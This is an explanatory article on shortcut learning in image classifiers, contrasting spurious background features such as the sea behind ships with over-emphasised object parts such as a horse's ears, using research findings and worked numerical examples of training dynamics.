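# Shortcut features in image classifiers: spurious backgrounds and over-emphasised object parts

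## What does it mean for an image classifier to take a shortcut?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "ship", "horse" or "car". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, programs that learn their rules from labelled examples. The network receives many pictures labelled "ship", with no definition of a ship, and can learn any pattern that separates them from the other pictures. Sometimes that pattern is a shortcut feature, an easily learned feature that the classifier relies on so heavily that it fails when conditions change.

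Most photographs of ships also show the sea, so a classifier can label most of them correctly by detecting water. A classifier that relies on water will miss a ship in dry dock. The sea is a spurious background feature, meaning something outside the object that often appears with the class but does not make the object a member of it.

A horse's ear is part of the horse and real evidence that the image shows one, but it becomes an over-emphasised part when a classifier gives it far more weight than that evidence warrants. If a fly hood covers the ears, the classifier no longer recognises the horse, even though the legs, mane and back are in plain view.

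This two-way division is not standard, and researchers have published far more evidence about backgrounds than about parts. The usual terms are broader. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "spurious correlations" and notes that related work uses other names, including shortcut learning and simplicity bias (the tendency of trained networks to rely on easily learned features and neglect harder ones). The title refers to a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary body language.

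### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. An 800 by 600 pixel picture takes 1.44 million numbers, and any single one is little help in telling whether the picture contains a ship.

A neural network processes these numbers in layers. In their review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe a typical progression. The first layer responds to edges at particular orientations and positions, and the second to small arrangements of edges. A third may combine these into shapes that correspond to parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. A feature is any property of the image that the network detects in this way. The network learns its features during training, without engineers choosing them, and many don't correspond to anything that has a name.

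The last layer turns the features into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. In the simplest case, each score is a weighted sum, found by multiplying the strength of each feature by its weight for that class and adding up the results. If a rippled blue texture has a large positive weight for "ship", water in the picture raises the ship score whether or not there is a ship.

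Training a classifier requires a measure of how wrong its scores are, called the loss. Stanford's *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from the university's computer vision course, gives the example of a cat picture that scores 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "car" and −1.7 for "frog", so the classifier labels it a car. Taking the exponential of each score (24.5, 164.0 and 0.18) and dividing by their total turns the scores into probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which here is −log(0.13), or 2.04. If "cat" had received a probability of 0.87, the loss would have been about 0.14.

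Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the loss is high. The training procedure computes how much a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. This list of slopes is the gradient. The procedure moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction, takes another small batch of images, and repeats until the average loss stops falling. LeCun and colleagues noted in 2015 that a large network may have hundreds of millions of weights.

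The loss depends only on the classifier's scores and the correct label. Jiang and colleagues point out that training therefore takes no account of a spurious attribute such as the background, and that the classifier may learn to rely on this attribute when it is strongly correlated with the label. If detecting water lowers the loss as much as detecting hulls, training does not favour either. This is still true of larger models and datasets. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of large general-purpose training sets, starts from the same premise, that ordinary training will pick up any shortcut feature that helps to reduce error.

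### Two kinds of test

After training, developers test the classifier on images it has not seen. They usually split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then come from the same distribution, so this is called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test. It reveals when a classifier has merely memorised its training images, but not when it identifies ships by the surrounding sea, because the ships in the test set are at sea as well.

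*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) found a shortcut on a real benchmark, PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs in twenty classes. It compared a deep neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises many small patches of a picture in one long list of numbers. For the class "boat", the network had an average precision of 77.20% and the Fisher vector classifier 70.88%, a gap small enough to suggest that both had found features of similar quality. But saliency maps, which show which image regions most influenced a prediction, highlighted the boat for the network and the water below it for the Fisher vector classifier. Bach and colleagues concluded that test error was "a superficial predictor of model quality" here. From the maps, they also expected the Fisher vector classifier to do much worse on boats out of the water,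 but they did not test this.

For horses the two scores were closer still, 81.60% and 80.45%, but the Fisher vector classifier had come to depend on a photographer's source tag in a corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The benchmark had been in use for most of a decade without anyone noticing the problem. The neural network used a shortcut too. For aeroplanes, it relied partly on the plain blue padding that the researchers' software had added at the edges of the pictures to make them square.

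Those classifiers are old, but it is easy to train a new one that scores well while relying on a shortcut. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained models to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark on a varying share of the zebra pictures. The watermark strongly influenced the models' decisions once 15% of the zebra pictures had it, but test accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. The models were learning about the animals as well as the watermark, so relying on the watermark did little visible harm at lower shares.

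An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test uses images from a different distribution than the training images, for example ships on land or horses with their heads hidden. Sometimes such a test arises without being designed. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the rate of pneumonia differs between hospitals.

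Networks with the same i.i.d. score can follow materially different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same network fifty times on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random aspects of training. On the i.i.d. test the fifty copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's i.i.d. score barely helped to predict its accuracy on the altered images. Pixelation is not a change of background, so the experiment does not show which features the copies used.

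In the fifty-copies case, a better rule may exist with an equally good i.i.d. score, and training happens not to select it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a worse case, in which using the shortcut improves the i.i.d. score. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks record a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that is not in the photograph, so a classifier that ignored them would score lower on the i.i.d. test, even though it is the classifier we want.

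### The definition, and what it leaves open

Most later work cites the definition of shortcut learning from Geirhos and colleagues, who describe shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. They place these rules in an ordering that starts with every possible rule and gets stricter at each step. They illustrate this with a toy task of telling pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

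| The rule relies on | Training images | i.i.d. test | o.o.d. test | Star or moon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative features | fails | fails | fails | "Star" if any pixel is white |
| Overfitting features | succeeds | fails | fails | Recall of individual training pictures |
| Shortcut features | succeeds | succeeds | fails | Position, or number of white pixels |
| Intended features | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | Shape |

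A simple three-layer network trained on these pictures classified new ones of the same kind very well. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance. In The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a magazine version of the argument, three of the same researchers stress that position and shape were equally valid solutions given the training set-up, so there was no reason to expect the network to use shape. People prefer shape because they already have an expectation that the pictures do not contain. The network's design also matters, because a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position in the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

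Whether a rule counts as a shortcut under this definition depends on the test. A rule that counts white pixels still works when the shapes move but fails when their sizes vary, so a single o.o.d. test can rule out one shortcut and miss another. It also depends on the classifier's purpose. For a program that sorts holiday pictures into coast and countryside, the sea is the right thing to detect. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often agree.

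Under this definition, a shortcut feature can belong to the object itself. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Texture is a real attribute of an animal, but it is a mistake to classify by texture alone. In another example, similar to the horse's ear, networks label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty, perhaps because it contains something like strings or a curved body.

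Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, describe three complementary lines of work. The first, which includes the work of Geirhos and colleagues, defines a shortcut as a feature that fails on out-of-distribution data. The second defines it as a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and the third as a feature that small adversarial changes to the image can disrupt. These definitions need not pick out the same features. For example, an ear is part of a horse, so its link to the label is hardly accidental, but a classifier that relies on the ear alone can fail badly under new conditions.

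Li and colleagues propose their own definition, which uses pairs of images to compare two features. For example, the features might be the sea and the hull, and the classifier might rely only on the sea. A ship at sea and a ship in dry dock have the same correct label but the classifier labels them differently, so the pair scores −1. A ship at sea and a gull over the same water have different correct labels but the classifier labels them the same, so the pair scores +1. The "shortcut bias" is half the difference between the average scores for the two kinds of pair. Here it is 1, the maximum, and the sea is a shortcut relative to the hull whenever the bias is above zero. The bias can be measured, but the definition is broad. Li and colleagues prove that if some feature matches the correct label perfectly, any classifier that is right sometimes but not always has at least one shortcut relative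 to that feature. Almost every imperfect classifier would qualify, and they narrow their own analysis to shortcuts that typically emerge early in training. The older criterion, a good i.i.d. score and a failure on a relevant o.o.d. test, is more useful in practice.

### Three senses of robustness

A classifier is robust to a particular change in its images if its accuracy holds up under that change. A classifier that is robust to changed surroundings can recognise an object against an unfamiliar background, or against none. One that is robust to occlusion can recognise an object when something else, or a mask, hides part of it. A classifier can have either kind of robustness without the other. If it identifies ships by the surrounding sea, it will still answer "ship" when a pier covers half the hull, but it will fail when the ship is in dry dock. If it identifies horses by their ears, it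 can recognise a horse on a beach or indoors, as long as nothing covers the ears.

The remaining sense concerns adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image, often too slight for a person to see, chosen to make a classifier err. Geirhos and colleagues regard them as a worst-case out-of-distribution test tailored to one model. An attacker searches for the classifier's weaknesses, whereas a new background or a badly placed fence post occurs regardless of them. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that these perturbations alter highly predictive patterns on which the network depends, so that adversarial errors are at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that a network that relies on a few simple features is brittle, since small changes can disrupt them. Neither argument establishes whether removing a classifier's reliance on the sea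 or the ear would make it harder to attack, because the patterns that an attack alters may have nothing to do with either.

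## How does a spurious background differ from an over-emphasised object part?

A classifier that relies on a horse's ear has taken a shortcut under some definitions but not others. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call the research landscape "terminologically fractured". This disagreement matters in practice because different definitions suggest different fixes.

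### Two definitions that disagree

In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) call a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on spurious features instead of relevant ones. Their running example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, but a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird, so the background is irrelevant. The sea is irrelevant to recognising ships for the same reason. But a horse's ear is relevant to recognising a horse, so a classifier that relies on it has not taken a shortcut in this sense, no matter how heavily it weights the ear.

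Niu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Roadblocks for Temporarily Disabling Shortcuts and Learning New Knowledge*, call any decision rule a shortcut if it relies on an easy-to-learn subset of the features. A task may have many useful features, but a network trained on limited data can succeed with a few of them and then have difficulty learning the rest. Under this definition, the features a shortcut uses can be relevant to the task. The ear rule counts as a shortcut because it leaves out the muzzle, mane, body and legs.

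Niu and colleagues believe that "simplicity does not mean bad" and advise against discarding any feature outright, whereas defining shortcuts as irrelevant would suggest removing them. Their training method disables a shortcut temporarily so that a second network has to learn something else, and then combines the two. In one of their examples, an ordinary network recognised mountain climbing by the mountain and the new network recognised it by the climber, and they call both features important. Their advice is good for an over-emphasised object part, such as an ear, but less convincing for a spurious background, such as the sea.

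*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) helps explain why researchers disagree. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but very few of the 65 machine learning papers first analysed relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it held on unseen data, whether a person would use it, or whether it was socially or ethically harmful. These criteria can give different answers. For example, the phase of the moon affects both the brightness of the night and the range of the tide, so brightness predicts the tide without causing it. A statistician would call that correlation spurious, but someone without a tide table could still use it. Similarly, the sea is a bad feature and the ear a good one when judged by relevance, but a rule based on either can fail on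 unseen data.

Some practical labelling schemes consider only relevance. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) describes one by Singla and Feizi, in which people looked at the image regions that most strongly activated a network's features. They labelled each region "core" if it was part of the object's definition and "spurious" if it only occurred alongside the object. The scheme has no label for a core feature, such as a horse's ear, that the network weights too heavily. An audit that uses the scheme could therefore flag the sea in the background but miss the over-emphasised ear.

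Li and colleagues use "core feature" more strictly, for a feature that matches the correct label in every image. They prove that such a feature cannot be a shortcut relative to any other feature. Some pictures of horses do not show an ear, so a visible ear is not a core feature under their definition and could still be a shortcut.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi et al., 2022) separates irrelevant features of text from necessary ones, a contrast close to that between the sea and the ear. The director's name in a favourable film review is irrelevant because replacing it does not change the sentiment. A negation word is necessary because the label may be impossible to work out without it, though the word alone is not enough to determine the label. Performance fell significantly when the researchers removed necessary features from a model's internal representation.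 Like the negation word, the ear is genuine but incomplete evidence.

The parallel is imperfect, because a horse is usually recognisable without its ears. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) gives "pointy ear" as a typical necessary but insufficient cause of the label "cat". That is reasonable for cats, although photographs of them do not always show the ears. In *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021), Wang and Jordan call a feature a sufficient cause of a label if adding it to an image that lacks it would change the label, as with a dog's face, and a necessary cause if removing it would change the label. A horse's ear is neither, because the label "horse" still applies when the ear is covered and does not apply to a picture of a child with the ear added. Wang and Jordan treat sufficiency as the mark of a non-spurious feature, so on a strict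 reading even the ear, taken alone, would be spurious.

### A worked example

Arithmetic makes the practical difference clearer. Imagine a ship classifier with two features, sea and hull, each equal to 1 if the picture shows it and 0 if not. The classifier answers "ship" when this score is positive:

ship score = 3 × sea + 1 × hull − 2

The table compares it with a classifier that gives the sea a weight of 0 and the hull a weight of 4.

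| Picture | Correct answer | Sea 3, hull 1 | Sea 0, hull 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at sea | ship | +2 | +2 |
| Car park | not a ship | −2 | −2 |
| Ship in dry dock | ship | −1 | +2 |
| Empty sea | not a ship | +1 | −2 |

The classifiers give identical scores to the ship at sea and the car park, so a test that contains only pictures like these cannot distinguish the classifiers. The classifier that relies on the sea gets both of the other pictures wrong.

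Suppose training adds a better feature without removing the old one, so that sea and hull both have a weight of 3. The ship in dry dock now correctly scores +1, but the empty sea still incorrectly scores +1. A hull weight of 4 and a constant of −3.5 would correct both errors, but doubtful cases would still depend on the water. If a pier hides half the hull and the hull feature falls to 0.5, the ship scores +1.5 at sea but −1.5 in dry dock, so the sea's weight should go to zero.

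When Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the Fisher vector classifier that had learned to detect boats by water, it classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane". In some pictures of sailing boats in front of the horizon, the area of the boat counted against the label "boat", because the boat hid the water.

Now imagine a horse classifier with five features, all of them parts of a horse:

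horse score = 3 × ear + 0.5 × (muzzle + mane + body + legs) − 2.5

One alternative gives all five parts a weight of 1 and keeps the constant at −2.5. Another drops the ear, as one would drop the sea, gives the other four parts a weight of 1, and lowers the threshold to 2.

| Picture | Correct answer | Ear 3, others 0.5 | All five 1 | No ear, others 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole horse | horse | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2 |
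| Horse with its ears hidden | horse | −0.5 | +1.5 | +2 |
| Toy horse ears on a headband | not a horse | +0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Horse's head over a stable door | horse | +1.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Cow with a horse-like body and legs | not a horse | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The classifier with the heavy ear weight misses the horse in a hood and accepts the headband. Equal weights get every picture right. Dropping the ear also corrects those two errors, but then the head over the stable door, where only the ear, muzzle and mane are visible, scores exactly 0, the same as the cow. Each of these two pictures shows two of the four remaining parts, so the classifier would accept both or reject both at any threshold. Because the ear distinguishes them, its weight should be lowered to a level in keeping with the other parts, and theirs should be raised.

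The heavy ear weight does give the head over the stable door a wider margin than equal weights would, and this is an advantage if the collection is mostly horse portraits.

Adding up the effects of individual parts can be a fair first approximation, although a real network combines its features in more complicated ways. *HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) replaced parts of ships in photographs with the same parts from other ships, in every combination of six parts, and recorded how often a classifier still named the correct type of ship. The effects of individual parts accounted for 63% of the variation in accuracy between combinations, and including interactions between pairs of parts raised this to 80%.

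### How much weight is too much?

Equal weights simplify the arithmetic, but some parts of a horse may be better evidence than others. Calling a part over-emphasised requires knowing how much weight it should have.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, provide a standard: the weight that the best possible classifier would give. They generated artificial data with two features, a core feature and a potential shortcut, and fixed how reliably each one indicated the label. Because they had made the data themselves, they could calculate the optimal classifier. They then put 900 combinations of the two features to the trained network and to the optimal classifier. For each of the two, they measured how closely its answers followed the shortcut feature and subtracted how closely they followed the core feature. The difference is its reliance on the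 shortcut, and the shortcut bias is

bias = reliance of the trained network − reliance of the optimal classifier

One network had a bias of 0.53, on a scale from −1 to +1. The subtraction is necessary because even the optimal classifier may use the weaker feature to some extent when the two features are correlated. Heavy use of a feature therefore doesn't prove over-emphasis.

Hermann and colleagues calculated the optimum for the distribution that produced the training data, but for a classifier in service, the relevant optimum is the one for the conditions in which it is used. If the features are independent of each other within each class, the optimal weight for a feature that is either present or absent is the logarithm of an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in pictures of the class divided by the odds in other pictures. The example below uses invented percentages to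 show how much the choice of distribution matters.

| Feature and conditions | Present in pictures of the class | Present in other pictures | Optimal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea, ordinary photographs | 95% | 5% | 5.9 |
| Sea, a harbour with many dry docks | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Ear, ordinary photographs | 90% | 10% | 4.4 |
| Ear, a stable where many horses wear hoods | 50% | 10% | 2.2 |

In the harbour example, the sea appears in half of the pictures with ships and half of those without, so it provides no evidence of a ship. In the stable example, the ear's weight falls by half but stays well above zero, because a visible ear is still evidence of a horse. Reducing that weight to zero would require adding horse-like ears to half of the pictures without horses. The two features need different repairs because the sea often appears without a ship, whereas horse ears rarely appear without a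 horse.

The first row shows that backgrounds should sometimes count. If a classifier will only ever see ordinary photographs, the optimal classifier uses the sea, and ignoring it lowers average accuracy. A weight of zero can be justified if conditions may change, or if errors on unusual ships matter as much as errors on usual ones. In the second case, the appropriate measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the classifier does worst. This presumably matters more to a port authority than to someone sorting holiday pictures.

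The independence assumption is also doubtful for parts. The ear and muzzle tend to disappear together, for example when the horse turns its head away, so they are partly the same piece of evidence and the optimal classifier would not count them as two. Nobody can calculate the optimal classifier exactly for real photographs, so calling a part "over-emphasised" is a judgement. The best support for that judgement is a test that hides the part and shows that the classifier fails although plenty of other evidence remains.

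### Borderline cases

The outline of the object is only a rough guide to which features are spurious. Szandała and Maciejewski (2021), in *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*, list the sea for a ship and the colour yellow for a cab as examples of the same problem. The yellow is on the cab, but cabs can be other colours. They propose detecting reliance on the background by measuring how much of a saliency map falls inside a box around the object. They acknowledge that this method cannot detect reliance on the cab's colour, because the colour is inside the box.

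Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, avoid this difficulty by separating what is constant within a class from what varies. They call the constant components *c* and the varying attributes *a*, which include colour, texture and posture as well as lighting and surroundings. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a class is then a product of three factors:

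P(class | c, a) = [P(c | class) / P(c)] × [P(a | class, c) / P(a | c)] × P(class)

The middle factor measures how much more common the attribute is in this class than in all pictures with the same components. If doves in the training set are mostly white, the factor is lower for brown feathers than for white ones, and a classifier will be less confident that a brown dove is a dove. If tractors usually stand in fields, the factor for "field" is far above 1 for the tractor class, and a classifier may label a harvester in a field as a tractor. The same mechanism applies to attributes of the object and of its surroundings. An ear does not fit either category neatly, because horses consistently have ears but pictures of horses don't always show them.

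Texture belongs to the object but is not confined to one part of it. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) reports a network that labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with high confidence. Blending a picture of the patterned cloth with one of a horse raised the confidence in "zebra", so the network was using mainly the stripes and almost ignoring the animal's shape. Stripes are still excellent evidence for telling a zebra from a horse. As with the ear, the sensible repair is to keep the stripes and give more weight to the shape. Whether such a network fails also depends on the test. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) finds that relying on particular spatial frequencies, meaning coarse or fine patterns of light and dark, helps under some test conditions and does harm under others.

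A watermark is a clearer case of a spurious feature, even when it lies across the horse's body. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water, but the source tag on the horse photographs in the PASCAL VOC benchmark comes from the photographer and is unrelated to horses. Outside the benchmark, a classifier loses nothing by ignoring the tag, while one that ignores the sea behind a bird loses information that is often correct. Steinmann and colleagues add that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious. If every horse photograph carried the tag, it would predict the label perfectly but still be irrelevant.

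Other objects in the picture usually count as background. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus and colleagues (2022) searched the web for pictures that showed a suspected spurious feature, such as a bird feeder, without the object that the label names. Four models trained on ImageNet still assigned these pictures to that object's class. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their classifier used wooden hurdles as evidence for "horse" and also responded to a horse and rider together, although neither a hurdle nor a rider determines whether an animal is a horse.

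It is harder to say whether a spider's web is background or part of the object, because the spider made it. Szandała and Maciejewski examined a network trained on ImageNet and found that, for the black-and-gold garden spider, only 11% of the saliency fell inside the box around the animal. Most of it was on the web. When they pasted a deer's head onto a picture of a web, the network labelled the result a black-and-gold garden spider. The network treated the web as sufficient evidence of that species, but a web is only good evidence that a spider is nearby, and doesn't show which species it is or whether the thing in the web is a spider.

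For some classes the surroundings are the right evidence. In another picture examined by Szandała and Maciejewski, the object detector drew its box around a person, while the network focused on the landscape and correctly classified the picture as "valley". The mountain in Niu and colleagues' climbing pictures is a mixed case, because climbing requires something to climb, but a mountain with nobody on it does not show climbing. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the bird's own features would be spurious.

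Parts that several classes share are a problem for the rule that a part should keep some weight. The presence of an ear is strong evidence when a classifier has to distinguish horses from ships. It doesn't help distinguish horses from zebras, so its optimal weight in that case is zero, even though the ear is a real part of the animal. Only a property of the ear that differs between the two animals, such as its shape, could still help.

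Mohammad and Younis measured how much classifiers that distinguish 26 types of vessel rely on the hull. The superstructure (the cranes, stacked containers or piping above the hull) mostly determines a vessel's type, and many types have broadly similar hulls. Yet 46% of one classifier's sensitivity to replaced parts lay in the hull (95% interval 41% to 52%). Mohammad and Younis do not call this over-emphasis, although it looks like it, because some types may have a distinctive hull. They also ran 476 trials in which they gave a ship a hull from a different type. The classifier chose the superstructure's type in 73% of the trials, the replacement hull's type in 4.8%, and a third type in the rest. The replacement hull thus often disturbed the decision, but rarely made the classifier choose that hull's type. Judging whether 46% is too much would require knowing how much a hull reveals about each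 type of ship, which the experiment did not measure.

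## Why does training produce both kinds of shortcut?

A feature's final weight depends partly on how well it predicts the class and partly on how quickly training increases that weight. Training increases whichever weights currently reduce the loss, and it nearly stops once the loss is small. A feature that is easy to detect can therefore end up with most of the weight, whether it is the sea around a ship or the ear of a horse.

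### The shrinking gradient

Suppose a classifier has to answer "ship" or "not a ship" and turns its score into a probability p that the picture shows a ship. For a picture of a ship the loss is −log(p), which is known as the cross-entropy loss. Increasing the score by a tiny amount lowers this loss by (1 − p) times that amount. Because the score is a weighted sum, increasing one weight by a tiny amount raises the score by that amount times the feature's value. Multiplying the two effects gives the change that one training step makes to the weight:

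change in weight = learning rate × (1 − p) × value of the feature

The learning rate is a small constant that scales the steps. The factor (1 − p) is 0.5 when the classifier is undecided and 0.01 when p reaches 0.99, so the steps become fifty times smaller. If a feature's weight is still small at that point, it will stay small for a long time, however good the feature is as evidence.

Now suppose that every ship in the training set is at sea and that no other picture shows water. Suppose also that the sea feature has a value of 3 in the ship pictures and the hull feature has a value of 1 (these numbers are invented). If both weights start at zero, every step adds three times as much to the sea's weight as to the hull's, so the weights grow in the ratio 3 to 1. A feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its value, so the sea contributes nine times as much as the hull. Longer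 training doesn't change either ratio, because both features' updates are multiplied by the same (1 − p) in every picture.

The sea thus supplies nine tenths of the score for a ship at sea, although the hull was just as reliable in the training pictures. If the dividing line is half that score, the classifier gets both the ship in dry dock and the empty sea wrong, as in the earlier ship example. Similarly, the ear supplies nine tenths of the score for a horse if the ear has the value 3 and the muzzle 1.

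Ordinary training pictures can correct a classifier's reliance on the sea more easily than its reliance on the ear. For a picture without a ship, the factor in the formula is −p instead of (1 − p), so a picture of empty sea that the classifier mistakes for a ship lowers the sea's weight. Horse ears rarely appear without a horse, so little in an ordinary training set lowers the ear's weight. Pictures of horses with hidden ears raise the muzzle's weight but don't change the ear's.

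A few exceptions can have a larger effect than many typical images. If 95 images of ships at sea each have p = 0.99, their combined push on the weight for the hull feature is 95 × 0.01, or 0.95. Five images of ships in dry dock, each with p = 0.3, contribute 5 × 0.7, or 3.5.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way one feature can use up the training signal for another. It considers two classes. Every picture in the first class has one feature and only some have a second, while pictures in the other class have neither. The second feature is therefore conclusive evidence of the first class, but the network is not highly confident when it classifies a picture that has only that feature. A horse's muzzle would be such a feature if every training picture of a horse showed the ears and only some showed the muzzle.

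*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a more general result. When a network's learning of two features is linked, making the stronger one even stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes an extremely wide network, two classes and two features, but the effect also appeared in experiments without these restrictions. In one demonstration, a small network trained to separate two sets of points in a plane used both the horizontal and the vertical direction. After the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal one. Longer training, a different network design and several standard methods against overfitting did not change this. According to the paper, starvation can also help, because ignoring weaker features may prevent overfitting if the strong feature is equally reliable in later tests.

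### When a perfect feature loses

Networks sometimes rely more on a shortcut feature than on a core feature that predicts the label better. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a small artificial dataset to study this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each example has a core feature that always equals the label (+1 or −1), a shortcut feature that is ten times as large but agrees with the label only 90% of the time, and 298 features of random noise.

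A linear classifier, which is a weighted sum of the features, classified all 1,000 of its training examples correctly. Its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A classifier that used only the core feature would have scored 100% on both sets.

The formula above explains why the classifier relies on the shortcut early in training. At the first step, the average change to the shortcut's weight is eight times the change to the core feature's weight, and the shortcut's contribution to the score is eighty times as large. About 100 of the training examples contradict the shortcut, but they did not correct the classifier because it used the noise to fit them. Some combination of the 298 random columns happens to match those examples' labels. New examples have different noise, so the classifier was right on only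 about 30% of those that contradicted the shortcut.

Puli and colleagues trace the preference to the max-margin solution, which training with cross-entropy approaches in the long run when a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly. Up to an overall scale, this solution has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. A feature that is ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to make the same contribution, so keeping the weights small favours the larger feature, here the shortcut. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the exceptions are few, the shortcut is large enough and there is enough noise to fit the exceptions. This classifier had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, so shortcut learning does not require more weights than examples,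 the condition other researchers had blamed.

Photographs contain plenty of incidental detail that could serve as the noise. A network might learn to identify the few ships in dry dock by a particular crane or patch of sky, and the few horses with hidden ears by the colour of a hood. It would then reach perfect training accuracy without learning to use the hull or the muzzle.

### Predictivity and availability

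Hermann and colleagues identify two properties that determine whether a network uses a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training set. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the image. In these terms, simplicity bias is a preference for available features. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks favoured a feature with a linear relation to the label over one that needed a more complicated calculation, sometimes even though the simpler feature was less predictive.

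The researchers built artificial data in which the core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever feature was more available. When the researchers amplified the shortcut enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even though it was less predictive. This reliance exceeded the optimal classifier's, and adding layers increased the bias.

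The researchers repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape gave evidence about the class. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the colour of the larger shape. When the circle was large enough relative to the square, the network relied more on the circle's colour even if the square's colour predicted the class more reliably. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, and Hermann and colleagues suggest this may be why networks use them so readily.

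They found support for this in Waterbirds, a benchmark that combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on pictures whose background suggested the wrong class. These experiments did not test object parts. A horse's ear covers few pixels, so if a network over-emphasises the ear, something other than its size must make it available, perhaps a sharp outline that the early layers detect easily.

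Hermann and colleagues derived a rule for the trade-off between a feature's reliability and its availability in a simple two-layer network. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is the distance, in standard deviations, from the dividing line to the average of each class. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has a μ of 0.84. Taken at face value, the rule implies that the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature is about 1.5 times as available. The derivation assumes an extremely wide network and very little variation within each class, and it approximates part of the calculation.

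The same analysis shows no availability bias in linear networks, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, probably because the data differ. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the classes overlap, so a linear classifier has one best solution, and enlarging a feature only shrinks its weight. In Puli and colleagues' data, many sets of weights classify every training example correctly, and the size of a feature helps determine which set training reaches.

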